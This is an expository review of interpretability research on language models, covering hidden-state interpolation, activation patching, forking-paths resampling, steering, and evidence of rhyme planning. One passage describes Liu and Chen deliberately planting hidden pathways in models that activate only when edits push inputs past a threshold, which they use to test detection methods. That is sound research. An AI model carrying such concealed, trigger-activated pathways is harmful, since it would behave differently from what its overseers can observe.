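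Models can also respond sensibly to inputs that no text produces. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, asked Llama 3 how many fruits a sentence of repeated "apple" tokens mentioned. The answer was normally 4, but when they reduced the weight of each "apple" in attention, the most probable answer was 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the weight. A sensible output therefore does not show that a model would reach a given state from text.

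Marro and colleagues also report that models including Llama, Gemma and Mistral give points between two token vectors a meaning distinct from both. If that happens in the middle of an interpolation, the path could cross a third region. The curve d(α) might not reveal this, because it records only the distance from the first output. Shinkle's measure uses both ends:

distance from A's output / (distance from A's output + distance from B's output)

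It equals 0.5 for any output equally far from both, whether that output is a blend of the two or resembles neither.

Work on "soft thinking", where a model receives a weighted average of token vectors at each reasoning step instead of one chosen token, provides a different kind of evidence. According to *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), this average stays within the manifold of the model's usual inputs, but an average of points on a curved surface can lie off that surface, as the centre of a circle does. In *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026), replacing the average with the vector of its most probable token changed the computation only slightly. This would happen if there were a plateau around each token, but also if one token had most of the weight in the average.

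Experiments that edit hidden states often produce unnatural vectors. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found them with three widely used methods. They also show how easily patching can create one. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

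Grant and colleagues call this difference harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs never use, since an edit can then produce the expected answer by a route the model would not normally take. An interpolation could also activate such a pathway, so the jump might come from the pathway rather than from a boundary that ordinary texts cross.

Researchers commonly check that edited hidden states look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits in Gemma 3 changed a hidden state's length by no more than 10% and its direction very little. An interpolation between unrelated prompts can't stay that close to its starting state, because it has to end at the other prompt's state.

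Closeness may not be enough in any case. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. A typical planted unit computed

max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later feedforward block, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any of their test prompts. The unit stayed at zero on all of those prompts and became active only when an edit pushed x past that limit. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew exactly which edits depended on them.

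They then tested whether an edited state's distance from natural states could identify the edits that gave the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edits that used a planted pathway produced states that were, if anything, closer to natural states than those produced by the other edits.

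Liu and Chen's alternative is to keep every later feedforward unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and to measure how much of the decision disappears. This worked well unless the planted pathway used only ordinary values in an unusual combination. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, where they had barred the method from using the directions that normally carry the answer.

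The same check would suit the interpolation test. If the jump remained when later units had to stay within their natural ranges, unusual activity in single units could not be causing it. Neither Janiak and colleagues nor Shinkle ran this check.

The flat parts of the curve are easier to interpret than the jump because they begin at states that real texts produce. They show that those states can change somewhat with little effect on the output. The jump lies further from both states, and the GPT-2 experiments suggest that a model is generally more sensitive around vectors it did not produce. Shinkle also raises the possibility that the boundaries lie outside the area that real texts occupy. In that case, "very" and "in" could each have a plateau even if no text crosses the boundary between them.

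For the lamb prompt, a researcher could instead write many openings that end in "Mary had a little lamb" and suggest, to different degrees, that Mary ate lamb, then compare the model's predictions. If the predictions changed gradually as the clues got stronger, a sharp jump on the straight line between two of the hidden states would be weak evidence of how the model processes real text.

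## Where completions of one prompt part ways

Interpolation creates vectors that ordinary text may never produce. Resampling avoids this problem by using only text the model wrote. A researcher has the model continue many times from some point in a completion and counts how often each ending occurs. Repeating this at every token shows where the completions of one prompt separate.

### Resampling at every token

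Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed this method, which they named Forking Paths Analysis, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. Their example is a story that begins "Billy woke up in a". The story will go one way if the next word is "hotel" and another if it is "spaceship". Less obvious words might matter too. For example, "in a" could usually lead to a summer holiday and "in the" to science fiction. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token would greatly change the outcome.

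The analysis starts with one completion, the base path. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. They append each token to the part of the base path before that position and have the model generate 30 continuations. A second language model extracts the outcome of each continuation, such as the final answer to a question.

Let o_{t,w} be the share of continuations that end in each outcome when token w stands at position t. The outcome distribution at that position is the average over the possible tokens:

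o_t = Σ_w p(w | text before t) · o_{t,w}

Here is how this might look after "Mary had a little lamb", with invented numbers:

| Next token | Probability | Continuations that become the rhyme | Continuations that become a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "its" | 0.6 | 98% | 2% |
| "and" | 0.3 | 80% | 20% |
| "with" | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

The overall share of rhymes is 0.6 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 84%. If the model then writes "with", the share falls to 10%.

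Because o_t is an average over the next token, the outcome distribution stays the same on average from one token to the next, as Bayesian source weights do. A token can therefore be a fork, changing the distribution by a large amount, only if the model had a substantial chance of writing a different token. For example, a token with a probability of 99% can change the share of any outcome by at most one percentage point, because the other tokens contributed only 1% of the average.

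The formula in the 2024 paper also weights each continuation by its probability. If the continuations come from ordinary sampling, probable ones already appear more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice and gives short, predictable texts extra influence.

### An answer that flips at token 34

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to token 34, the most common outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the outcome distribution collapsed to "Mia Sara". Continuations with "Robin" at that token instead ended very differently.

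This fork is easy to understand because the token names the answer, but others are stranger. In a maths problem about electricity use, the most common answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on whether an opening parenthesis came after "weekly consumption". *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) selects forks by a different method and reports that 83% of them, on one set of competition problems, came during or right after a key reasoning step. The two findings are compatible because the methods detect different things.

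To count sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a statistical model that divides each curve of outcomes into segments. The share of base paths with at least one sudden change varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Base paths with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Following coin flips | 0% |
| Writing a story | 7% |
| Maths problems (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Maths problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
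| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |

The story task is closest to the lamb example. GPT-3.5 received an opening sentence and two possible endings, and had to finish the story with one of them. There were about 30 stories, so 7% is roughly two. A story with no set ending might fork more often. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) shows one way to study open-ended text, using a language model to judge how much each token changes the meaning of the continuations.

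A base path without sudden changes can still contain many tokens where another choice would have changed the outcome. The team estimated the chance that a model sampling along the base path would never pick such an alternative. The average for each task was between 13% and 33%, and for stories it was 27%. Small risks add up over a long text. If each of 150 tokens has a 1% chance of changing the outcome, the chance that none of them does is only 22%. So a completion about the rhyme might show no sudden changes even though it has many tokens where another choice could have led to dinner instead.

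### Long stretches and sudden changes

Analysing one base path took about a million tokens, but 30 continuations still give only a rough estimate. If half of all possible continuations end in a given answer, the share in a sample of 30 is typically off by about nine percentage points. A curve of such estimates fluctuates even if the true distribution is constant.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this movement was noise. They analysed 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations per branch and 1.77 billion tokens in total. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as they would if sampling noise were the only cause. In an example with 1,000 continuations per branch, the curve was almost smooth except at a few forks, so most tokens hardly affected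 the answer.

They used this pattern to reduce the number of continuations needed. Their method finds the sudden changes, divides the text at those points, and pools the counts from neighbouring tokens within each segment. This was as accurate as using five times as many continuations when they sampled five at every fourth token, and 3.3 times as many when they sampled 30.

On the 21 questions with the biggest changes, smoothing gave slightly worse estimates near the forks than the raw counts did. Sampling at every sixteenth token mostly missed the forks. The experiments covered only short answers to exam questions, so they don't show whether stories have the same long, stable stretches. An AI agent, Silico, did the research and wrote the first draft of the paper under human direction.

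The hidden states change with every token, so they could move a long way through representation space even while the outcome distribution stays stable.

### Reading and steering the outcome

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used ten maths problems to train a linear probe on Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model. The probe predicts the outcome distribution o_t from the model's hidden state at token t. Its loss on held-out tokens was 0.11, where 0 would be a perfect prediction. Always predicting the most common answer gave a loss of 0.85.

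A good prediction could come from the text alone. If the working already mentions a loss of 3%, any competent reader can guess the final answer. Zur and colleagues therefore gave the same text to another model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict Llama's outcomes. The probe's loss was 0.19, so Gemma's states gave about nine tenths of the improvement that Llama's own states gave over the 0.85 baseline. Only the remainder might reflect something specific to Llama.

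Even that remainder is uncertain. Gemma is the smaller model, so its hidden states may represent the text less well. The probes were also tested on tokens held out from a small set of texts. Neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, so a probe could do well by recognising which part of which text a token came from. Testing the probes on new problems would rule this out.

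*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a training method that starts new branches where a model's expected answer shifts. One version of the method estimates this shift from hidden states.

Zur and colleagues also tried to change the outcome by steering. In their main example, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit, but the base path ended with a 3% loss. At token 114, the model wrote "loss" in "we can calculate the loss", and the right answer became much less likely.

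To steer towards an answer, they took the average hidden state from 500 completions that gave it and subtracted the average from 500 that didn't. They added this difference at a chosen token and at every later one, then sampled ten continuations. Their measure was

success = share that reaches the answer with steering − share that reaches it without steering

Success was fairly high before token 114 and then dropped almost to zero. Across positions in this example, success and the answer's unsteered probability, both on logarithmic scales, had a correlation of 0.57. The average over four examples was 0.64.

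Four examples are very few, and Zur and colleagues chose questions on which the model was uncertain. The positions within each example aren't independent, because they share most of their text. If both curves drop at token 114, that one drop can produce much of the correlation.

They conclude that steering works best when the model is unsure, but the correlation is with the probability of one particular answer, which is different from uncertainty. If 95% of continuations already reach the target, the model is quite certain, and steering can add at most five percentage points.

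### Different solutions or different words

In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined whether completions with different outcomes also have different hidden states. They used the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote 512 responses to each problem. The team grouped the responses by their arithmetic, so that 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1) counted as the same solution.

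They then cut each response at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its length. At each cut, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens up to that point, then averaged the results over all responses with the same solution. On a two-dimensional plot, the paths for different solutions started close together and gradually moved apart.

The plot makes the separation look clearer than it is. Its axes come from the hidden states of the final answers, so they show the directions in which answers differ. The second average also removes the scatter among individual responses, which may overlap even if their averages don't.

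Fang and colleagues compared pairs of individual responses by calculating the probability that two responses with the same solution are more alike than two with different solutions. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also calculated this score for text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces from the words alone.

| | Whole response | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|
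| Hidden states | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Text embeddings | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The hidden states averaged over a whole response barely distinguished one solution from another. Averages over just the final answer distinguished solutions very well, but so did the text embeddings. Many responses contained exactly the same answer, which made solutions easy to distinguish with embeddings. The different words in the answers are enough to explain the separation.

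*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) found a similar divergence outside mathematics. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote several continuations of the same book passage, the average similarity between them fell quickly at first and then more slowly. This average doesn't show whether the continuations differed in subject or only in wording.

Fang and colleagues add "The final answer is" to an unfinished response, let the model answer, and average the hidden states over that answer. A search program can use these averages to keep branches that seem to lead to different solutions. With 16 responses per problem, Qwen3-8B found 69% of the possible solutions this way, compared with 62% by ordinary sampling.

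On chemistry and programming tasks, the search found more varied solutions with these hidden states than with text embeddings of the same answers. This suggests the hidden states contain useful information beyond the answer's wording. But the forced answers still differ in wording, so a stricter test would compare the hidden states at "is", the last word of the added phrase, which is the same in every branch. For the lamb prompt, a researcher could add "This text is about" to every unfinished completion and compare the states at "about".

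### Held by a region or by the text

Steering failed after token 114 in the book example. One explanation is that the hidden states had entered a stable region and the push was too weak to move them out. People usually mean this when they say that a model has committed to an answer.

A simpler explanation is the text already written. After token 114, it says that the next step is to calculate a loss. Steering changes the hidden states from the chosen token onwards, but attention can still use the unchanged states at "loss" and all earlier words. A completion that has reached "with mint" would be hard to steer towards the rhyme for the same reason.

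A related problem is that the steering vector separated the answers best when it came from tokens near the end of the completions. Zur and colleagues note that the answer had probably already appeared in the text by then. The vector may therefore represent something like "the text says 3% profit". Adding it to a text that says "loss" would then contradict that text.

Steering success could also fall without any boundary, because the same push changes a probability less when that probability is close to zero, as in the two-dimensional toy example. If steering always multiplied the odds of an answer by 7.4, it would raise a probability of 40% to 83% but a probability of 1% to only 7%, which would look like strong resistance.

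Zur and colleagues report only one strength of push. Increasing the push in small steps, as in the interpolation test, could help distinguish these explanations, because a stable region should produce a jump in the log odds.

Texts that imply an answer without stating it would also help. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a way to make them, in which GPT-5 changes a few words in a model's reasoning so that it points to the opposite answer without stating that answer. If steering also failed on these texts, a stated answer couldn't be the reason for the failure.

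Models can settle on an answer before they write it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point after which a model's preference among a fixed set of answers no longer changes. In its tests, this point sometimes came before the answer appeared in the text. Steering shifted the preference locally, but the experiment did not show that it controlled the final answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model's visible reasoning begins, a probe can predict whether the model will call an external tool. Steering changed many of these decisions, but not all. Before the visible reasoning begins, the model has written nothing that could commit it to a decision, but the prompt may already strongly favour one option.

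In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) directly compared the influence of text and hidden states in three 32-billion-parameter models that write out long reasoning before they answer. These models often propose an answer and then continue with a word such as "Wait". At each proposed answer, the team added the same request for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones. They always took the hidden state at the last word of the request, so the current word could not explain the difference.

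They then took proposals after which the model had backtracked. Either they added a confident sentence to the text, or they steered the hidden state at the last token of the proposal. The table shows the changes across the three models, in the percentages that the paper reports:

| Change | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens | Next token is a word such as "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Confident sentence added | +15.9 to +44.2 | −2.7 to −31.0 |
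| Neutral sentence added | +6.2 to +23.8 | +6.3 to −10.8 |
| Hidden state steered | +10.5 to +26.2 | −47.9 to −70.8 |

Steering had a larger effect on the next token, but the confident sentence was more likely to make the models stop reasoning soon afterward. Perhaps the models could still attend to the sentence after the effect of a single edit to their hidden states had faded. The neutral sentence also had a considerable effect, so confident wording was not the only cause. When the team tried to make the models doubt a final answer, steering at full strength worked better than changing the text. Both the words and the hidden states affect whether a model stops, and neither result depends on a region with a sharp border.

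Editing a hidden state can also affect a completion indirectly, by changing the words that the model then builds on. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakened a direction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favours common words, and tested this on three maths problems. In one, the edited model followed "There are 4 friends" with "invited" instead of a comma, then counted the birthday host, whom the unedited model had left out. The new word alone may have changed the solution. Giving the unedited model "There are 4 friends invited" would show whether it did.

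### An attractor for wrong answers?

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) makes the strongest claim that regions hold a model to a completion. Akarlar argues that wrong answers form an attractor, a region that draws in nearby hidden states and is hard to leave. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two false completions. For example, it sometimes completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with "Naypyidaw", which is correct, but more often with "Yangon". Correct and false completions usually diverged at the first token.

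Akarlar then swapped hidden states between correct and false runs of the same prompt, one layer at a time. At the most effective layer, inserting a state from a false run turned 87.5% of correct runs false. Inserting a state from a correct run corrected at most 33.3% of false runs. Averaged over all layers, the figures were 68.5% and 16.0%.

This asymmetry could arise simply because false answers were more common. Without any patching, new completions of these prompts were correct only 10.4% of the time, so if swapping a hidden state merely disrupted a run, the model would often end with a false answer. The controls, such as patching in a state from an unrelated prompt, cover only the attempts to correct a false run. To show that false states have a special effect, Akarlar would also need to patch unrelated states into correct runs.

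Correction improved from 12.5% to 33.3% when the patch covered four steps instead of one, which is another argument for the attractor, but each figure comes from only 24 trials. The same single-step patch at layer 20 corrected 12.5% of runs in one set of trials, 20.8% in another and 29.2% in a third, so noise could account for much of the improvement. Akarlar describes the layer results as exploratory and calls for at least 100 trials per condition.

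In a further test, a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted how often each prompt would lead to a false completion, with a correlation of 0.776. But within two of the three larger categories, such as prompts about invented people and theories, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative. The hidden state seems to carry information about the kind of prompt, but little about how one prompt's completions will divide.

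### Recovering from a wrong turn

A reasoning model's first step strongly influences the outcome but doesn't determine it. If a model could never leave a region after a wrong turn, it should rarely recover from an early mistake. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested this by giving reasoning models either a correct first step or a slightly altered, incorrect one, followed by "Alternatively". Accuracy was much lower after the incorrect step. It was also below 100% after the correct step, even though that step contained the right conclusion.

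*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured how likely Qwen3-4B was to recover from different points in its failed attempts at competition maths problems. The researchers cut each attempt at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples shown, many continuations from early cuts succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at some later point and stayed low.

Part of this pattern arises because the researchers selected failed attempts, so the chance of success had to fall somewhere before the end. The pattern is still informative because the chance fell suddenly and the model rarely recovered afterwards. Experiments that insert a mistake, such as the one with altered first steps, avoid this selection. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) also inserts an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's reasoning and measures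 recovery by comparing the model's accuracy with and without it.

Words like "Wait" are a poor sign of recovery, since most of the apparent second thoughts in the study by Cheng and colleagues led back to the same answer. In 84–89% of the reasoning texts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, although it stated that answer about five to nine times on average. Steering the model towards confidence, starting at one of the earlier proposals, shortened the rest of the text by 1,323 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

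Hidden states show some signs of revision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, several clusters of hidden states became more common when a model's preferred move changed. The same clusters appeared whether the model switched from the best move to a worse one or from a worse one to the best, so they seem to reflect the change itself rather than the discovery of an error.

Training can also affect how well a model recovers from an early mistake. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that training models to continue from the beginnings of failed solutions helps them recover from misleading early steps. To test this, the researchers cut wrong solutions to 131 maths questions at points from 10% to 90% of their length and sampled 32 continuations from each.

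## Signs of the coming text before it is written

All completions of a prompt share the hidden state at its last token. That state may already favour "its" or "with" as the word after "lamb", and it may contain information about much later words, but it cannot determine which word the sampling software will draw. Zur and colleagues' probes predicted final answers from the middle of a solution, where the text had often already revealed the answer. A better test needs a word that affects the choice of earlier words.

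In a rhyming couplet, the end of the first line gives an early sign of the coming text because it limits how the second line can end. Several other words have to come before the rhyme, and they should lead up to it. Researchers call it planning when a hidden state represents a later word and also shapes the words before it.

### A rhyme at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected to find that the model wrote the second line word by word and selected a rhyme only at the end. Alternatively, it could have represented a rhyme before starting the line.

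To trace the computation, the team trained a second network to imitate the model's feedforward blocks. This network has 30 million units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The team labeled each feature by the texts that activate it. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line.

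The imitation is imperfect, so the team checked the finding by editing Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. They tried the edit at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only when they made it at the line break. The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the team suppressed these features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

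In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With "green" injected after "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% may include near-synonyms. Neither word rhymes with most first lines, so these trials show how much a feature at the line break can control the line's ending, but not how often the model uses such a feature without intervention.

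The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. This may be because their 30 million features don't include every word, or because the model doesn't always plan. They describe the cases in the study as selected successes, which prove that a mechanism exists but not that it is common.

### The same question in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't edit Claude's hidden states, and training an imitation network takes a lot of compute. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used simpler edits to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Like Zur and colleagues, they steered with the difference between two average hidden states, such as those for lines rhyming with "pain" and lines rhyming with "sick". They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added the result, v, at a single token. Each average came from 85 first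 lines, and they tested the steering on 20 other lines with 50 completions each.

Adding v at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Adding v at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The result at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. If that word is "brick", the hidden state there presumably contains information about how "brick" sounds, so making that state resemble one for "pain" is much like changing the word in the prompt. The model might not use the sound until it reaches the end of the second line.

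Maar and colleagues therefore also examined the words in between. They took a second line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model complete the rest. In all the models, the new ending belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, so the earlier words in the line had made such an ending more likely.

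The test worked nearly as well when the team steered the model towards a different rhyme from the first line's. The first line's topic can't easily explain that result, although it could produce the same pattern without steering. For example, a first line about the moon may lead to a second line about the night, whatever the rhyme.

They also tested questions whose answers need "a" or "an", such as "a heart" or "an eye". Steering at the question mark changed the article as well as the answer in all 23 models, even though the models write the article before the noun. This is a very short plan, but it occurs outside poetry.

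Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found similar short plans but little sign of longer ones. They gave Qwen-3 models texts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because the answer is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Features for "accountant" were active at "is", and switching such features off made "an" less likely. These features acted mostly through other features. When the team strengthened them but froze all the others, so that the change could not spread through the network, most of the benefit disappeared.

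Researchers steered language models writing couplets by weakening the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a new one. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the words written under steering did not clearly make the new rhyme more likely. With the steering still on, the models produced it about as often after the words of their original line.

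This may be because Qwen-3 usually began the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then directed attention back to the first line, which brought the rhyme sound forward. Only a minority of couplets had a feature for a specific word in advance, and these often involved set phrases such as "in the night".

The two studies disagree about whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme, possibly because their tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the second line's own words were the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept a strong push towards the new rhyme in place, which could hide a small contribution from those words. Both studies found stronger planning in larger models, though Maar and colleagues saw signs of it even in models with 1 billion parameters.

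### Information that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information a probe can decode at the line break with the information the model uses there. They tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

For each layer and position, a linear probe was trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, then tested on 200 others. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so each first line had only one continuation. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme considerably better than probes at the first word of the new line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was indistinguishable from zero.

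Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They ran a model on "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and replaced hidden states with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the model used the replaced states to choose its rhyme, the second line should rhyme with "fear" instead. In one successful case, it ended in "appear". The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme when they replaced the states in all layers at one position:

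| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched this model one layer at a time, the rhyme word mattered in the lower layers, and the line break mattered instead from around layer 30 of 62. The line break's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. As a control, they replaced the state at the rhyme word with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather. Neither replacement produced the other rhyme, so the effect wasn't due to general disruption.

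Ma and Rui traced the handover in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attended almost entirely to the rhyme word. To isolate the heads' contribution, they ran the "fright" line with only the state at the rhyme word replaced and recorded what the five heads sent to the line break. Inserting only those five outputs into an unedited run changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state, so the heads reproduced about 90% of the effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the 90% is a rough estimate. A separate steering test with ten rhymes showed the same contrast between the three large models.

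In the other models, the line break contains information about the rhyme that hardly affects the second line. Through attention, the line break can collect information about "fright", the word before it, and a probe can read that information there. But every later position can also attend to "fright" directly. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme even in higher layers, where the line break must already have collected information about the original word. That information was evidently too weak to prevent the change.

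A probe can also predict later text that the model has not planned. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the number ten steps ahead, although the model only has to add two each time. For this reason, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if a feature represents a later word and also influences the words the model writes before that word.

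### What control tasks add

Another problem with probes is that a probe may learn from its own training to predict a word that the language model has not yet computed. Suppose the hidden state at the line break identified the word "fright" but contained nothing about possible rhymes. If many of the probe's training couplets paired "fright" with "night", the probe could learn that pairing and predict "night" correctly.

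Ma and Rui cite Hewitt and Liang, who proposed control tasks for this problem in 2019. A control task keeps the hidden states but gives the probe arbitrary labels, for example by always pairing "fright" with "spoon". Researchers then compare the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels

A probe that gets 80% on real rhymes is mostly memorising pairs if it also gets 75% on arbitrary partners. If it gets only 20% on arbitrary partners, the hidden states make real rhymes much easier to predict than arbitrary ones.

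As a different kind of control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text from The Pile to predict tokens at various distances ahead. The probes got worse with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, so the strong signal in the couplets depends on the rhyme scheme and isn't present in text generally.

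In prose completions of the lamb prompt, the hidden state at "lamb" therefore probably has little information about the exact word eight tokens later, though it could still favour a topic. Neither kind of control can show that the model uses the information a probe detects. A probe can have high selectivity and still detect something that later layers don't use, as the patching results at the line break illustrate.

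### Reading a state with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens turns a hidden state from a middle layer into a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. Unlike training a probe, using the lens doesn't require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly to study Claude Sonnet 4.5.

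An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer state directly by the readout matrix W. This assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. The Jacobian lens first estimates how to translate between them. If h is the state at some layer and position, a small change in h leads to changes in the last-layer states at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, the relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer:

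J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

where norm is the model's usual normalisation step.

The earlier two-dimensional toy shows why the translation matters. Its readout gives "its" the first coordinate as a score and "with" the second. Suppose that a middle-layer state is (2, 1) and that the later layers, on average, swap the two coordinates. The logit lens reads (2, 1) and gives "its" 66.5%. The Jacobian lens reads (1, 2) and gives "with" 66.5%, which is closer to what the state will actually cause. (The toy leaves out normalisation.)

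Averaging over many prompts is meant to find what a state generally makes the model likely to write, rather than its effect in one text. But if a direction made "mint" more likely in recipes and less likely by the same amount elsewhere, the effects would cancel out and the lens would miss it. The lens also covers only words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

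Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to repeat the couplet experiment. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then swapped the "fight" and "light" components of the hidden states, leaving the rest unchanged. The model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". This supports the finding that a later word can shape earlier ones in a Claude model. But they swapped the components at every position, so the experiment doesn't show that the line break alone was responsible.

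The lens can also reveal information that has no effect on the continuation. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens. The team replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. So if "dinner" appeared in the lens after "lamb", the model might be able to say that the text was about dinner, but the component for "dinner" might not cause it to write about mint sauce.

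Usually no more than about 25 words are meaningfully active in the lens at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in hidden states. Distances between hidden states therefore depend mostly on other information, and two states with different upcoming words in the lens could still fall into the same cluster on a map.

### When one kind of animal runs out

It's hard to say in advance where a completion in ordinary prose will change direction. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, used a task where such changes are easy to identify. They asked five open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to name as many animals as they could. Models, like people, tend to list several related animals, such as "dolphin, whale, shark", and then move on to another group. Leckie and colleagues counted a switch whenever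 an animal shared no category with the one before it. Each model completed the same prompt 100 times.

They applied the Jacobian lens to the four models that had one available. At each point in a list, they took the 25 words with the strongest lens scores and counted the animals that belonged to the current category and had not yet appeared. When this count was lower, the model was more likely to switch categories. In every model except Qwen, the count was more strongly linked to switching than the number of unnamed animals left in the category, which can be worked out from the text alone. The hidden states therefore seem to add something to what the list itself reveals.

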